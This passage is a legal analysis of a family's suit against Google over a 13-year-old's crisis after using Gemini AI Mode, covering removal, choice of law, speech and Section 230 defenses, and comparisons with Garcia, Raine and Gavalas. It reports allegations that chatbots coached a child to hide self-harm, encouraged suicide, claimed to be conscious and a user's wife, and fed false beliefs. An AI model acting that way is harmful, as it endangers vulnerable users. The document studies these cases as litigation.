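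*Casola* could matter if the clerk was slow to accept the complaint. California courts generally date an electronic filing to the day it arrived, even if a clerk accepts it later. The complaint could therefore be dated 2 November even if the clerk accepted it on 4 November, which would also explain why EdTech Law Center dates the suit to the 4th. If Google's notice of removal reached the federal court before the clerk accepted the complaint, the family could argue that the removal had no effect. Nothing published so far shows that this happened.

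### The deadline for objecting

A plaintiff has 30 days from the notice of removal to object to a procedural defect, and a judge cannot remand the case for such a defect without a timely request. The Ninth Circuit treats the rule about home-state defendants as procedural (*Lively v. Wild Oats Markets*, 2006), so the family loses that objection if its lawyers do not raise it in time. If Google filed its notice on 4 November, the deadline was Friday, 4 December.

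The deadline does not cover objections to the court's basic power to hear the case. If the parties turned out not to be from different states, the judge would have to send the case back to state court even after years of work, but that looks very unlikely here.

Emma's lawyers may also be able to return to state court by dropping the federal suit and filing again. Federal rules let plaintiffs drop a suit without the judge's permission until the defendant files an answer or asks for summary judgment. After refiling, the lawyers could try to serve Google within minutes. Google could again try to remove the case before being served, and the family would have lost a month or more.

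The family's lawyers may also have decided not to contest the removal. Federal court has stricter rules on pleading fraud and on using later safety changes as evidence. The family would also normally need a unanimous jury there, while nine of 12 jurors are enough for a civil verdict in California state court. But a dispute about remand would delay discovery, and the lawyers need Google's records more than they need to be in state court. The case is now in the same federal district as *Gavalas*, the suit over an adult Gemini user's suicide, so a ruling in that case may influence Emma's judge.

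### How a judge would choose between the two states' laws

State law still applies if the case moves to federal court. In *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts hearing diversity cases must apply state law to the substance of the dispute. In *Klaxon v. Stentor* (1941), it held that they must also use the local state's method for choosing between different states' laws. A federal judge in San Jose should therefore choose the same law as a California state judge would.

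California's Supreme Court set out that method in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006) and applied it again in *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). The judge first asks whether the two states' laws differ on the particular issue. If they do, the judge asks whether each state has a real interest in having its own law applied. If both do, the judge applies the law of the state whose policy would be impaired more if its law were not applied. Courts call this last step comparative impairment, and it does not involve deciding which state's law is better or fairer.

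Judges choose which state's law applies issue by issue, so they can apply one state's law to one part of a case and another's to the rest. In *Kearney*, a brokerage's staff in Atlanta had recorded calls with clients in California without telling them, which was legal in Georgia but illegal in California. The court applied California law to future calls. It refused to award damages for past ones because the company might reasonably have relied on Georgia law.

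*McCann* is the best precedent for Google. Terry McCann was exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma in 1957, while workers installed a boiler designed by a New York company. He later moved to California and fell ill there. Oklahoma law barred his claim because too many years had passed, but California law did not. The court applied Oklahoma law. It held that a state can have an interest in limiting the liability of companies that do business there, even those based elsewhere, and that a state ordinarily has the stronger interest in what happens inside its borders.

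Google would say that Emma's case is easier than McCann's. She lived, went to school and used the laptop in North Carolina. North Carolina has decided how far companies such as Google that supply products to its residents should be liable.

The family would answer that Google made the decisions they complain about in California. Unlike the boiler company, Google is based in the state whose law the plaintiff wants to use, so California has an interest in how it behaves. The family can also cite *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), in which the relatives of a Mexican man killed in a California car crash sued the Californian drivers. The court refused to apply Mexico's limit on damages, reasoning that Mexico had no interest in protecting Californians from paying Mexicans. By the same logic, North Carolina gains little from protecting a Californian company against a child from Charlotte. However,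 the crash in *Hurtado* happened in California, and *McCann* later took a broader view of a state's interest in limiting liability.

Based on these precedents, I expect most judges would lean slightly towards North Carolina law, at least for the strict liability claims.

Google's own contract may help the family avoid North Carolina law. Its ordinary terms of service have long provided that California law governs disputes about its services, regardless of the usual rules for choosing between states. Google has generally treated Search on school accounts as an additional service under those terms, rather than part of its core education package. If the terms covered Emma's use of AI Mode, her lawyers can hold Google to the clause, and Google would have difficulty objecting because it wrote the clause itself. California courts readily enforce such clauses, and in *Nedlloyd Lines v. Superior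 Court* (1992) the state Supreme Court applied one to claims that went beyond breach of contract.

This argument may fail if the contract between Google and the school has different terms. Google has agreed with some public bodies to leave the choice of law unstated. If Emma's lawyers relied on one helpful sentence in the terms, they would also have to accept the rest, including any limits on liability, although a minor can usually cancel a contract. They will want to read the whole contract first.

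The judge might not raise the choice-of-law question. California courts apply their own law unless a party asks for another state's and shows why it should apply. Google is the party with a reason to ask, and it could do so in a motion to dismiss. The judge might wait to decide until discovery shows where Google's staff made the relevant decisions.

### The eight claims under each state's law

North Carolina's product liability statute provides, "There shall be no strict liability in tort in product liability actions" (N.C. Gen. Stat. § 99B-1.1). This rule would bar the family's first two claims regardless of the evidence about AI Mode.

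| Claim | Under California law | Under North Carolina law |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability: design defect | Available if AI Mode is a product. | Barred by statute. |
| Strict liability: failure to warn | Available for risks that Google knew of or could have known of. | Barred by statute. |
| Negligence: design | Available. Any fault of Emma's reduces her damages. | Available, but she must prove that Google designed AI Mode unreasonably. Any fault of hers could end the claim. |
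| Negligence: failure to warn | Available, with damages reduced for fault. | Available, except for obvious risks. Fault could end the claim. |
| Negligence: general | Available, though doubtful if the family can't prove a defect. | Available, and most useful if AI Mode is not a product. Fault could end the claim. |
| Fraudulent concealment | Available if Google had a duty to disclose. | Broadly similar. Careless use of AI Mode is no defense, but reliance on Google's silence must be reasonable. |
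| Negligent infliction of emotional distress | Requires serious distress. | Requires a severe condition that professionals recognise and diagnose. Fault could end the claim. |
| Companion chatbot law | Available if the statute covers AI Mode and protects users outside California. | Not available, because the claim exists only under California's statute. |

Whether AI Mode is a product would matter much less under North Carolina law, because the strict liability claims fail there either way.

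The negligence claims would also be harder to prove. For a design claim, section 99B-6 requires the injured person to show that the manufacturer acted unreasonably and that its conduct caused the harm. She must also prove either that the manufacturer unreasonably rejected a safer, practical design that would not have made the product much less useful, or that the design was so bad that a reasonable person who knew the facts would not use the product.

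The first option fits the family's complaint that schools had no separate switch for AI Mode. The second is unlikely to succeed because millions of people use the search tool without trouble. Under North Carolina law, the burden of proof would stay with Emma, whereas California's risk-benefit test can shift it to Google.

Chapter 99B also does not fit software very well. Under it, a court considers what the manufacturer knew or could have done when the product "left the control" of the manufacturer, but AI Mode runs on Google's computers and arguably never leaves Google's control. The two sides would therefore disagree about which date counts, as they would under California's rule on warnings.

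For warnings, the difference between the two states' laws may not matter much. Section 99B-5 also covers a manufacturer that learns of a substantial risk after the product has left its control and does not take reasonable steps to warn people. Emma's lawyers could argue that, because of reports published in early 2026, this rule required Google to warn schools while she was still using AI Mode.

### Contributory negligence and a 13-year-old

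North Carolina is one of the few states that still follow contributory negligence. Under this rule, an injured person whose own carelessness helped cause the injury recovers nothing, even if the defendant was far more careless. Section 99B-4 applies much the same rule to product cases. California abandoned contributory negligence in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975) and now reduces damages in proportion to the plaintiff's fault.

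If a jury valued Emma's injuries at $1 million and found her 10% to blame, she would receive $900,000 on a negligence claim under California law and nothing under North Carolina law.

Emma was 13, which gives her some protection against a defence of contributory negligence. North Carolina courts treat children under seven as incapable of contributory negligence. From seven until a child's 14th birthday, they presume that the child is incapable of it, but the defendant can try to prove otherwise. From 14, they presume that the child is capable of it. Google would therefore have to show that Emma was mature enough to recognise the danger and failed to take the care that an ordinarily careful child of her age, ability and experience would have taken.

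Some of the family's own evidence would help Google do that. The complaint presents Emma as a straight-A student, which suggests that she was more capable than most children her age. She had also noticed that she could not stop talking to the AI and asked it for help, which a jury might read as proof that she understood the risk. I think it better shows that she was trying to protect herself and couldn't, and a judge might well agree that no reasonable jury could blame a 13-year-old for that. Google's lawyers would also have to think hard before telling a jury that a suicidal child was at fault.

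Her mental state further complicates the argument. If Google's software caused the crisis, as the family alleges, then her failure to stop using it was arguably part of the injury. Google would have to show that she was careless earlier, perhaps in December, when she was allegedly still well but had less reason to see any danger.

The parents' conduct should matter less, because North Carolina courts do not normally count a parent's carelessness against the child in the child's own suit. Google therefore could not defeat Emma's claims just by arguing that her parents should have taken the laptop away at night.

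Contributory negligence is also no defense if the defendant's conduct was wilful or wanton, which roughly means that the defendant knowingly ignored a danger to others. The allegation that Google's leaders knew Gemini 3 Flash was dangerous would therefore matter more under North Carolina law, because proving it could also defeat this defense to the ordinary negligence claims.

The emotional distress claim depends on medical records in either state, but North Carolina's requirement is more specific. In *Johnson v. Ruark Obstetrics* (1990), the state's Supreme Court defined severe emotional distress as a disorder such as chronic depression or a phobia, or another severe and disabling condition that professionals generally recognise and diagnose. Emma's lawyers say that Gemini wrongly convinced her that she had several major disorders. To win this claim in North Carolina, they would need a doctor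 to testify that she developed a condition that meets the court's definition.

Punitive damages would be smaller as well. North Carolina caps them at three times the compensation or $250,000, whichever is greater. If Emma received $1 million in compensation, she could get at most $3 million in punitive damages, compared with a practical limit of just under $10 million in California.

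## Garcia v. Character Technologies and the social media trials: product or speech

Google has two federal defenses that would apply under either state's law. The First Amendment limits when a court can make someone pay for speech, and Section 230 shields online services from liability for content that others supply. A third defense, that AI Mode is not a product, matters mainly under California law, where it could end both strict liability claims. Appeals courts have had little chance to apply these defenses to chatbots, so judges mostly rely on a Florida case about Character.AI, a series of social media rulings and a 1991 decision about a mushroom guide.

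### Garcia and Google's part in it

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mainly to chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months, spent more time alone in his room and quit his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 Sewell asked the chatbot what it would say if he "came home" to it right away. It encouraged him, and moments later he took his own life.

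Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, along with its two founders and Google. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

Google had not made or distributed the app, so Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component of it. Under Florida law, a component supplier is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier played a substantial part in building it into the finished product and this made the product defective. Character.AI's founders had worked on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model, as Google engineers before leaving in 2021. Conway held that Google would not be liable just because Character.AI had used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the app's model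 began at Google, and that the app could not have run without the specialised computing Google supplied.

Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge of it. She relied on allegations that Google's researchers had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's text. A Google spokesperson strongly disagreed, saying that Google and Character Technologies were entirely separate and that Google had made no part of the app, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*.

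In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman worried that this reasoning could make any company that licenses a model strictly liable for whatever other firms build with it. He also pointed out that Google might have dealt with its researchers' concerns after 2021, a possibility Conway could not consider at that stage.

Emma's parents don't need either theory, because Google runs AI Mode itself. The old research may help them more, because if Google's staff warned years ago that people read too much into chatbot text, Google will find it harder to argue that the danger to Emma was unforeseeable. But the warning concerned a different model and wasn't specifically about children in distress.

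### How Conway separated design from expression

American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. Conway cited failed suits over video games and Dungeons & Dragons, in which families blamed the stories for a death or an attack. She contrasted them with a Florida suit in which a man hit by a Lyft driver said the company's app had distracted the driver. The trial judge there treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not any idea it expressed.

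Garcia objected to the app's design and to what its chatbots wrote about sex and suicide. Her complaints about the design were that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked reporting tools, gave chatbots human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway held that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She wrote that the conversations may have been what hurt Sewell, but "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

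That last step is generous to Garcia, since a chatbot's design makes every one of its harmful messages possible. Goldman calls the distinction "illusory" because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He adds that design choices are a form of expression, and that courts cannot constitutionally force companies to fix some supposed defects, such as the lack of age checks.

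His point about age checks has weakened since he made it. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. The point matters even less in Emma's case, because Google could already tell from her school account that she was probably a child. His other criticisms are stronger, but they apply much less to the missing switch, which a jury can judge without ruling on Gemini's words.

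Conway also let the negligence claim proceed, because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. Emma's parents can say much the same. Conway dismissed the intentional infliction of emotional distress claim, finding that the conduct was not outrageous enough and was not aimed at Garcia. Emma's lawyers avoided the outrageousness requirement by alleging negligent infliction instead.

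### Whether a chatbot's text is speech

The defendants in *Garcia* argued that chatbot text is speech and that users have a right to receive it. Conway agreed that a company can assert its users' rights, as a beer seller did for young male customers in a US Supreme Court case. But at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the text was speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to an AI tool.

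This is the shakiest part of the ruling. Barrett wrote only for herself, and she was discussing AI that removes other people's posts. AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that a chatbot communicates ideas through characters and dialogue, which was enough for the Supreme Court to protect video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The free-speech group FIRE warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that, without First Amendment protection, governments could control the information AI systems give people. That warning fits AI Mode better than Character.AI. If a state banned AI Mode from answering questions about an election, hardly any judge would deny that the ban raised a free-speech issue.

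Recent rulings on social media feeds do not settle whether Gemini's output is protected speech. A federal judge in California told Google, Meta and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Those algorithms select other people's posts, whereas Gemini writes its own sentences.

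Even if Google showed that Gemini's replies are speech, it could still lose, because people can be liable for some kinds of speech. In July 2026, Google failed to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

Two older California cases are closer to Emma's. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents sued Ozzy Osbourne and his record company after their 19-year-old son listened to Osbourne's songs and took his own life. An appeal court held that the First Amendment barred the claim because the songs were not aimed at causing an immediate suicide. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), teenagers racing around Los Angeles to find a disc jockey for a radio station's contest forced another driver off the road, killing him. The state Supreme Court upheld the verdict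 against the station, holding that a physical injury is not excused merely because words caused it.

Gemini was writing to one child in real time, after she had said she was planning her funeral, which is closer to the radio station urging on its listeners than to a record sold to the public. But the station had encouraged the race, so the family would have to show from the full chats that Gemini similarly encouraged Emma, and did not just answer her questions badly.

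### The January 2026 settlement

No appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling. On 7 January 2026, the parties told her court that they had reached a mediated settlement "in principle", according to LexisNexis' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. The parties did not disclose the terms. The Florida court dismissed *Garcia* and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST.

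The case settled before a jury could decide whether the app had contributed to Sewell's death or whether Google had supplied a component. Conway had also left the speech question for later, and never had to answer it. Emma's lawyers can still cite her order, but it does not bind a judge in California, and it applied Florida law on what counts as a product.

Google's decision to settle Garcia is weak evidence that it expected to lose on the law, because a company may pay to avoid a trial about a child's death even if it expects to win.

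### Two California judges on strict liability

In California, state and federal judges have disagreed over whether social media counts as a product. Thousands of people accuse Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap of designing their services to addict children. Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees the state cases in Los Angeles, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees the federal ones in Oakland. They ruled on very similar complaints within about a month of each other in autumn 2023.

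| Issue | Kuhl (state court) | Gonzalez Rogers (federal court) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Dismissed. The platforms are not tangible products, and each user has a different experience of them. | Allowed for some features, which she judged one at a time. |
| Negligence | Allowed. | Allowed for some features. |
| Section 230 | Does not protect the companies' own design choices. | Protects some features, including the lack of default time limits, but not weak parental controls. |
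| First Amendment | Does not bar the negligence claims. | Protects how often a company sends its own notifications, but not most of the other features. |

Gonzalez Rogers asked whether each alleged defect resembled a fault in a physical object or an objection to ideas. She readily placed the alleged defects in parental controls in the first group, because medicine bottles and televisions have such controls too. The missing switch for AI Mode is a similar defect, except that a school, rather than a parent, would operate the switch.

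Her approach helps the family more than Kuhl's does, and Emma's case is now in her federal district. But other judges there don't have to follow her, and California's Supreme Court has not decided whether this kind of software is a product.

Kuhl's reasoning resembles Google's argument in *Gavalas*, reported by Mealey's, that product liability does not suit a chatbot whose replies change. That is a fair objection to treating a particular reply as a defect, but it applies poorly to the missing switch, because no school had one.

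If Kuhl's view prevails, the family would lose two of its eight claims but keep the negligence claims. The first Los Angeles trial shows how much negligence claims can be worth.

### The K.G.M. trial

The plaintiff, known as Kaley or K.G.M., testified at 20 that she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a young child. She blamed the platforms for her depression and anxiety. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in landmark social media addiction case*, by the advocacy group EPIC, lists endless scrolling, push notifications and algorithms that amplify harmful material among the features at issue.

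Her lawyers had to show that these features harmed her regardless of what she was watching. Kuhl repeatedly told the jury not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026).

The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, Huamani and Ortutay reported in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. On 25 March 2026 it found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing or operating their platforms and liable for failing to warn of the risks. It awarded $3 million in compensation and held YouTube responsible for 30% of it, Good Morning America reported. According to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026), the jury added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. YouTube's share of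 the $6 million total was therefore $1.8 million.

On 9 June Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found "substantial evidence" that YouTube's features encouraged addictive use regardless of content, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. In Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), the plaintiff's lawyers also quoted her finding that the evidence suggested YouTube had put profit ahead of young users' safety. Meta appealed, and YouTube joined it in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The appeal could give California trial judges their first binding guidance on whether they can separate the design of these services from their content.

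Tech Policy Press' *Meta Verdict Sharpens EdTech Litigation Against Google's Chromebooks* argues that no company should study the social media verdicts more carefully than Google. The verdicts are encouraging for families, and part of Emma's case fits them well. She allegedly exchanged thousands of messages a month with the AI and asked it how to break her addiction to it.

But K.G.M.'s lawyers could win without discussing content, while Emma's parents base much of their case on what Gemini told her. If they relied on their safest legal theory and a judge gave the jury the same instruction to ignore content, the jurors could hear how often Emma used AI Mode but might have to disregard the family's strongest evidence, the alleged coaching on how to hide her self-harm.

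### Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) is the strongest authority against treating words as products. The Ninth Circuit, the appeal court above Emma's judge, decided the case. Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, claiming that the book contained misleading information about deadly species.

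The court held that strict product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. The readers could have brought a product liability claim over a poisoned binding, but not over errors in the text. The judges feared that authors and publishers would stop sharing ideas if they were strictly liable for every error.

Google can say that Gemini's replies are words, like the text of the mushroom guide. This would be a strong argument against the claims about the eulogy, the supposed diagnoses and the advice on hiding self-harm.

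The family's best reply comes from the opinion. The judges accepted that other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. They suggested that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might be a product too. Emma's lawyers can argue that AI Mode is a tool whose safeguards failed. That argument is stronger for the safeguards than for the text AI Mode produced, because a eulogy for a 13-year-old is more like a page of a book than a compass reading.

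*Winter* also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no general duty to check the accuracy of its books. That holding should help Google less, because Putnam neither wrote nor edited the guide, while Google built the model that wrote to Emma and could change how it responded. The readers also complained about factual errors, whereas the family's most serious allegation would be just as bad even if every fact Gemini gave her were correct.

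### Section 230 and Lemmon v. Snap

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 so that websites would not be liable for everything their users posted. Under the Ninth Circuit's test from *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the defense applies only if the defendant provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the information.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) shows how a design claim can avoid Section 230 immunity. Three young men died when their car left the road at very high speed, shortly after one of them opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed how fast a user was moving. Their parents said Snap knew young people believed the app would reward them for recording speeds above 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit let the negligent design claim proceed. It reasoned that Snap's duty to make a reasonably safe product had nothing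 to do with publishing, and that Snap itself had made the filter and the reward system.

The court has since refused to let families avoid Section 230 simply by calling a claim a design claim. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), a 16-year-old took his own life after users of an anonymous messaging app bullied him. The court rejected the claim that anonymity was a design defect, because the harm came from other users' messages, but allowed a claim that Yolo had falsely promised to unmask and ban bullies. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a 15-year-old boy used a dating app that matched him with men who sexually assaulted him. The court held that Section 230 barred his claims for defective design, negligence and failure to warn, because Grindr could meet the proposed duties only by policing its users' communications.

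State courts have been more receptive to design claims. Massachusetts' highest court held in April 2026 that Section 230 did not stop the state from suing Meta over Instagram's features, according to Mondaq's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided that it could not yet hear an appeal from Gonzalez Rogers's rulings that could have clarified the court's own rule. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that companies must now wait until the end of a case to appeal. This could matter a great deal to Emma's lawyers, because if her judge rejects Google's Section 230 defense early on, Google would normally have to hand over its internal documents before it could appeal.

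### Is Gemini's text "supplied by others"?

Emma's case differs from *Yolo* and *Grindr* because no other user bullied or assaulted her, and the messages came from Google's own model. Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and Google would struggle to deny partial responsibility for text its software wrote. The two legislators who drafted the law, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, said in 2023 that it should not cover AI-generated text. What legislators say decades later does not bind courts, but the law's wording supports their view.

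Google's best counterargument applies only to AI Mode, which searches the web and writes up what it finds. Courts have protected companies that rework other people's material. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a star rating averaged from customers' reviews was still the customers' content. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), another appeals court protected Google when a search result ran together fragments of two court cases and made a man look like a child abuser.

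Those decisions should protect AI Mode when it quotes or links to a web page, and may protect a close summary. They give much weaker support for protecting a reply that draws on the conversation, since no website had written advice on how this particular girl should keep her distress from her family. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a company loses protection if it materially contributes to what makes content unlawful. A model that turned general information into such advice would be making that kind of contribution.

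Under this distinction, Section 230 could protect Google from some of the family's allegations about what the software said but not others. If Emma asked about suicide and AI Mode repeated a passage from a website, Google has a reasonable Section 230 defense for that reply. The defense will probably fail if Gemini coached her on secrecy with text it generated itself. Google's records should show which pages, if any, the software used for each answer.

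Google would also have trouble combining its two federal defenses. To use Section 230, it must argue that Gemini's text is somebody else's information, but the more natural First Amendment argument is that the text is Google's own speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's video recommendations were the company's own expression and therefore fell outside Section 230. The defendants in *Garcia* avoided this problem by relying on users' right to receive speech, which does not require identifying the speaker. Google could try the same approach, though a jury may be reluctant to accept that a suicidal 13-year-old had a right to receive these replies.

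### Which of Emma's allegations are safer

These rulings suggest that the family's allegations face very different risks from Google's speech and Section 230 defenses.

| Allegation | Design or words | Risk from these defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Schools had no separate switch for AI Mode | Design | Low. It closely resembles weak parental controls. |
| Google built AI into Search and ChromeOS without telling parents | Design and business conduct | Low. |
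| Google's products never alerted an adult | Design | Fairly low. An alert would respond to Emma's messages and need not change Gemini's. |
| AI Mode let her continue for months without a lock or limit | Design | Moderate. A judge may see a limit as a restriction on how much a company can say. |
| Gemini did not direct her to real help in time | Both | Moderate. The family is objecting to what Gemini should have written. |
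| Gemini convinced her that she had psychological disorders | Words | High for strict liability, lower for negligence. |
| Gemini supplied information about suicide | Words | High, especially if it came from a website. |
| Gemini coached her on hiding self-harm | Words | High for strict liability. Section 230 is unlikely to help Google. |

凤凰网 reports that the complaint connects the design to long, unsupervised use by children, which is the connection Conway accepted.

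Emma's lawyers will still need Gemini's replies to prove that a missing safeguard harmed her. Their best approach is probably to use the replies as evidence that the safeguard was missing, rather than treat each one as a separate defect. For example, they could argue that Google should have designed AI Mode to stop an ordinary conversation once a child repeatedly mentioned suicide, and use the later messages to show that the conversation continued.

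A judge could then let jurors read the chats to decide whether the safeguard existed and would have protected her, but tell them not to hold Google liable just because they found the words offensive. Google would object that this is still a claim about speech. The objection has some force, but a rule that ends a conversation regardless of the chatbot's opinions is easier to defend than one that dictates those opinions.

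## Gavalas v. Google and Raine v. OpenAI: proving that a chatbot caused the harm

If Emma's claims get past the speech and Section 230 defenses, her parents must still prove that AI Mode caused her crisis. No jury seems to have decided whether a chatbot caused a user's harm. *Garcia* settled before a jury could decide, and the two suits closest to Emma's, *Gavalas v. Google* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, are still at an early stage. Both concern users who died, which makes one part of causation harder for their families to prove than for Emma's.

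### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Gemini for everyday help, such as with his writing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). He died on 2 October 2025, after two months of conversations that allegedly drew him into delusions. His father, Joel, sued Google and Alphabet in federal court in San Jose on 4 March 2026.

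AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* summarises the complaint. In August 2025 Jonathan upgraded to a newer Gemini model, and the chatbot allegedly began calling itself "Xia" and saying it was conscious and was his wife. In late September it allegedly sent him on armed "missions" near Miami International Airport. The complaint says it then encouraged him to take his own life, and he died the next day. His account had triggered 38 internal flags for self-harm and violence, but nobody at Google intervened.

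The two main claims are wrongful death through negligence and defective design. The father also sued under California's unfair competition law. Google replied publicly that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

On 15 May Google asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that product liability claims are not suited to a chatbot's changing replies and that the father had alleged no basis for his unfair competition claims, Mealey's reported. No ruling on the motion was public by early December 2026. Google will probably save most of its arguments about causation for later, when the court weighs evidence.

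The 38 flags could matter to Emma's case. If Google's systems flagged messages this way in the Gemini app, her lawyers will want to know whether the systems did the same in AI Mode, how many of her messages were flagged and whether any employee saw the results. Flags would show that Google could detect the danger, but not that acting on them would have prevented her crisis.

The Gavalas complaint also contains "reams of conversations" between Jonathan and the chatbot, according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. None of Gemini's replies to Emma are public, so outsiders can judge the Gavalas family's account of what caused the harm much better than hers.

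### Google's April 2026 safeguards

In early April 2026, about five weeks after the Gavalas suit and three weeks after Emma's crisis, Google announced changes to how Gemini handles conversations about suicide. It worked with clinical experts to redesign a "Help is available" feature so that once the feature appears, the option to contact professional help stays on screen for the rest of the conversation. KQED reported that Google also said it had trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs and to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact".

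The second change is more relevant to Emma's case than the first, because a model trained to question false beliefs might have challenged her belief that she had several major disorders. The announcement was about the Gemini chatbot, though, so her family would have to find out whether Google made the same changes to AI Mode.

The federal bar on using later safety improvements to prove a defect does not keep out documents written before Emma's crisis. Google presumably worked with clinicians for some time before it announced the redesign. If someone wrote in a January email that hotline notices disappeared too quickly, that email would be admissible to show what Google knew. The dates also help the family. After Joel Gavalas sued on 4 March, Google promised to improve Gemini's safeguards. The alert about Emma's document came 13 days later.

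Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who directs the bioethics program at Santa Clara University, asked KQED who decides, and how, what happens "when the crisis pops up." Emma's lawyers could ask Google's engineers the same question. If nobody with clinical training had tested how AI Mode responded to a distressed child, that would be evidence of carelessness, but the family would still have to show that the lack of testing led to Emma's injury.

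### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. He died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, they claim strict liability and negligence, both for defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and unfair competition.

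Adam Raine's parents blame his death on "deliberate design choices". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported that their complaint alleges OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. Without the text of the messages, ChatGPT's higher total is only weak evidence that it kept the subject going, because a message urging Adam to call a suicide hotline would also count as a mention.

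OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life (MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025)). It also said that, by his own account, he had recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT (Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). OpenAI argued that a full reading of the chats shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (International Business Times UK's *Adam Raine* (2025)).

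The 100 referrals help both sides. OpenAI can argue that it pointed Adam to help and he did not take it, while his parents can argue that the software detected the danger more than 100 times and kept talking to him. Google's statements about hotlines in *Gavalas* and in Emma's case are open to the same objection.

In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated Adam's suit with 11 others so that one judge could manage them together. OpenAI supported coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused every case until a coordinating judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

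Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that by 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits and OpenAI was arguing that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Schulman does not seem to have ruled on that argument yet. A decision from him on causation would not bind Emma's judge, but it would probably be the first detailed one under California law.

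### The misuse defense and the terms of use

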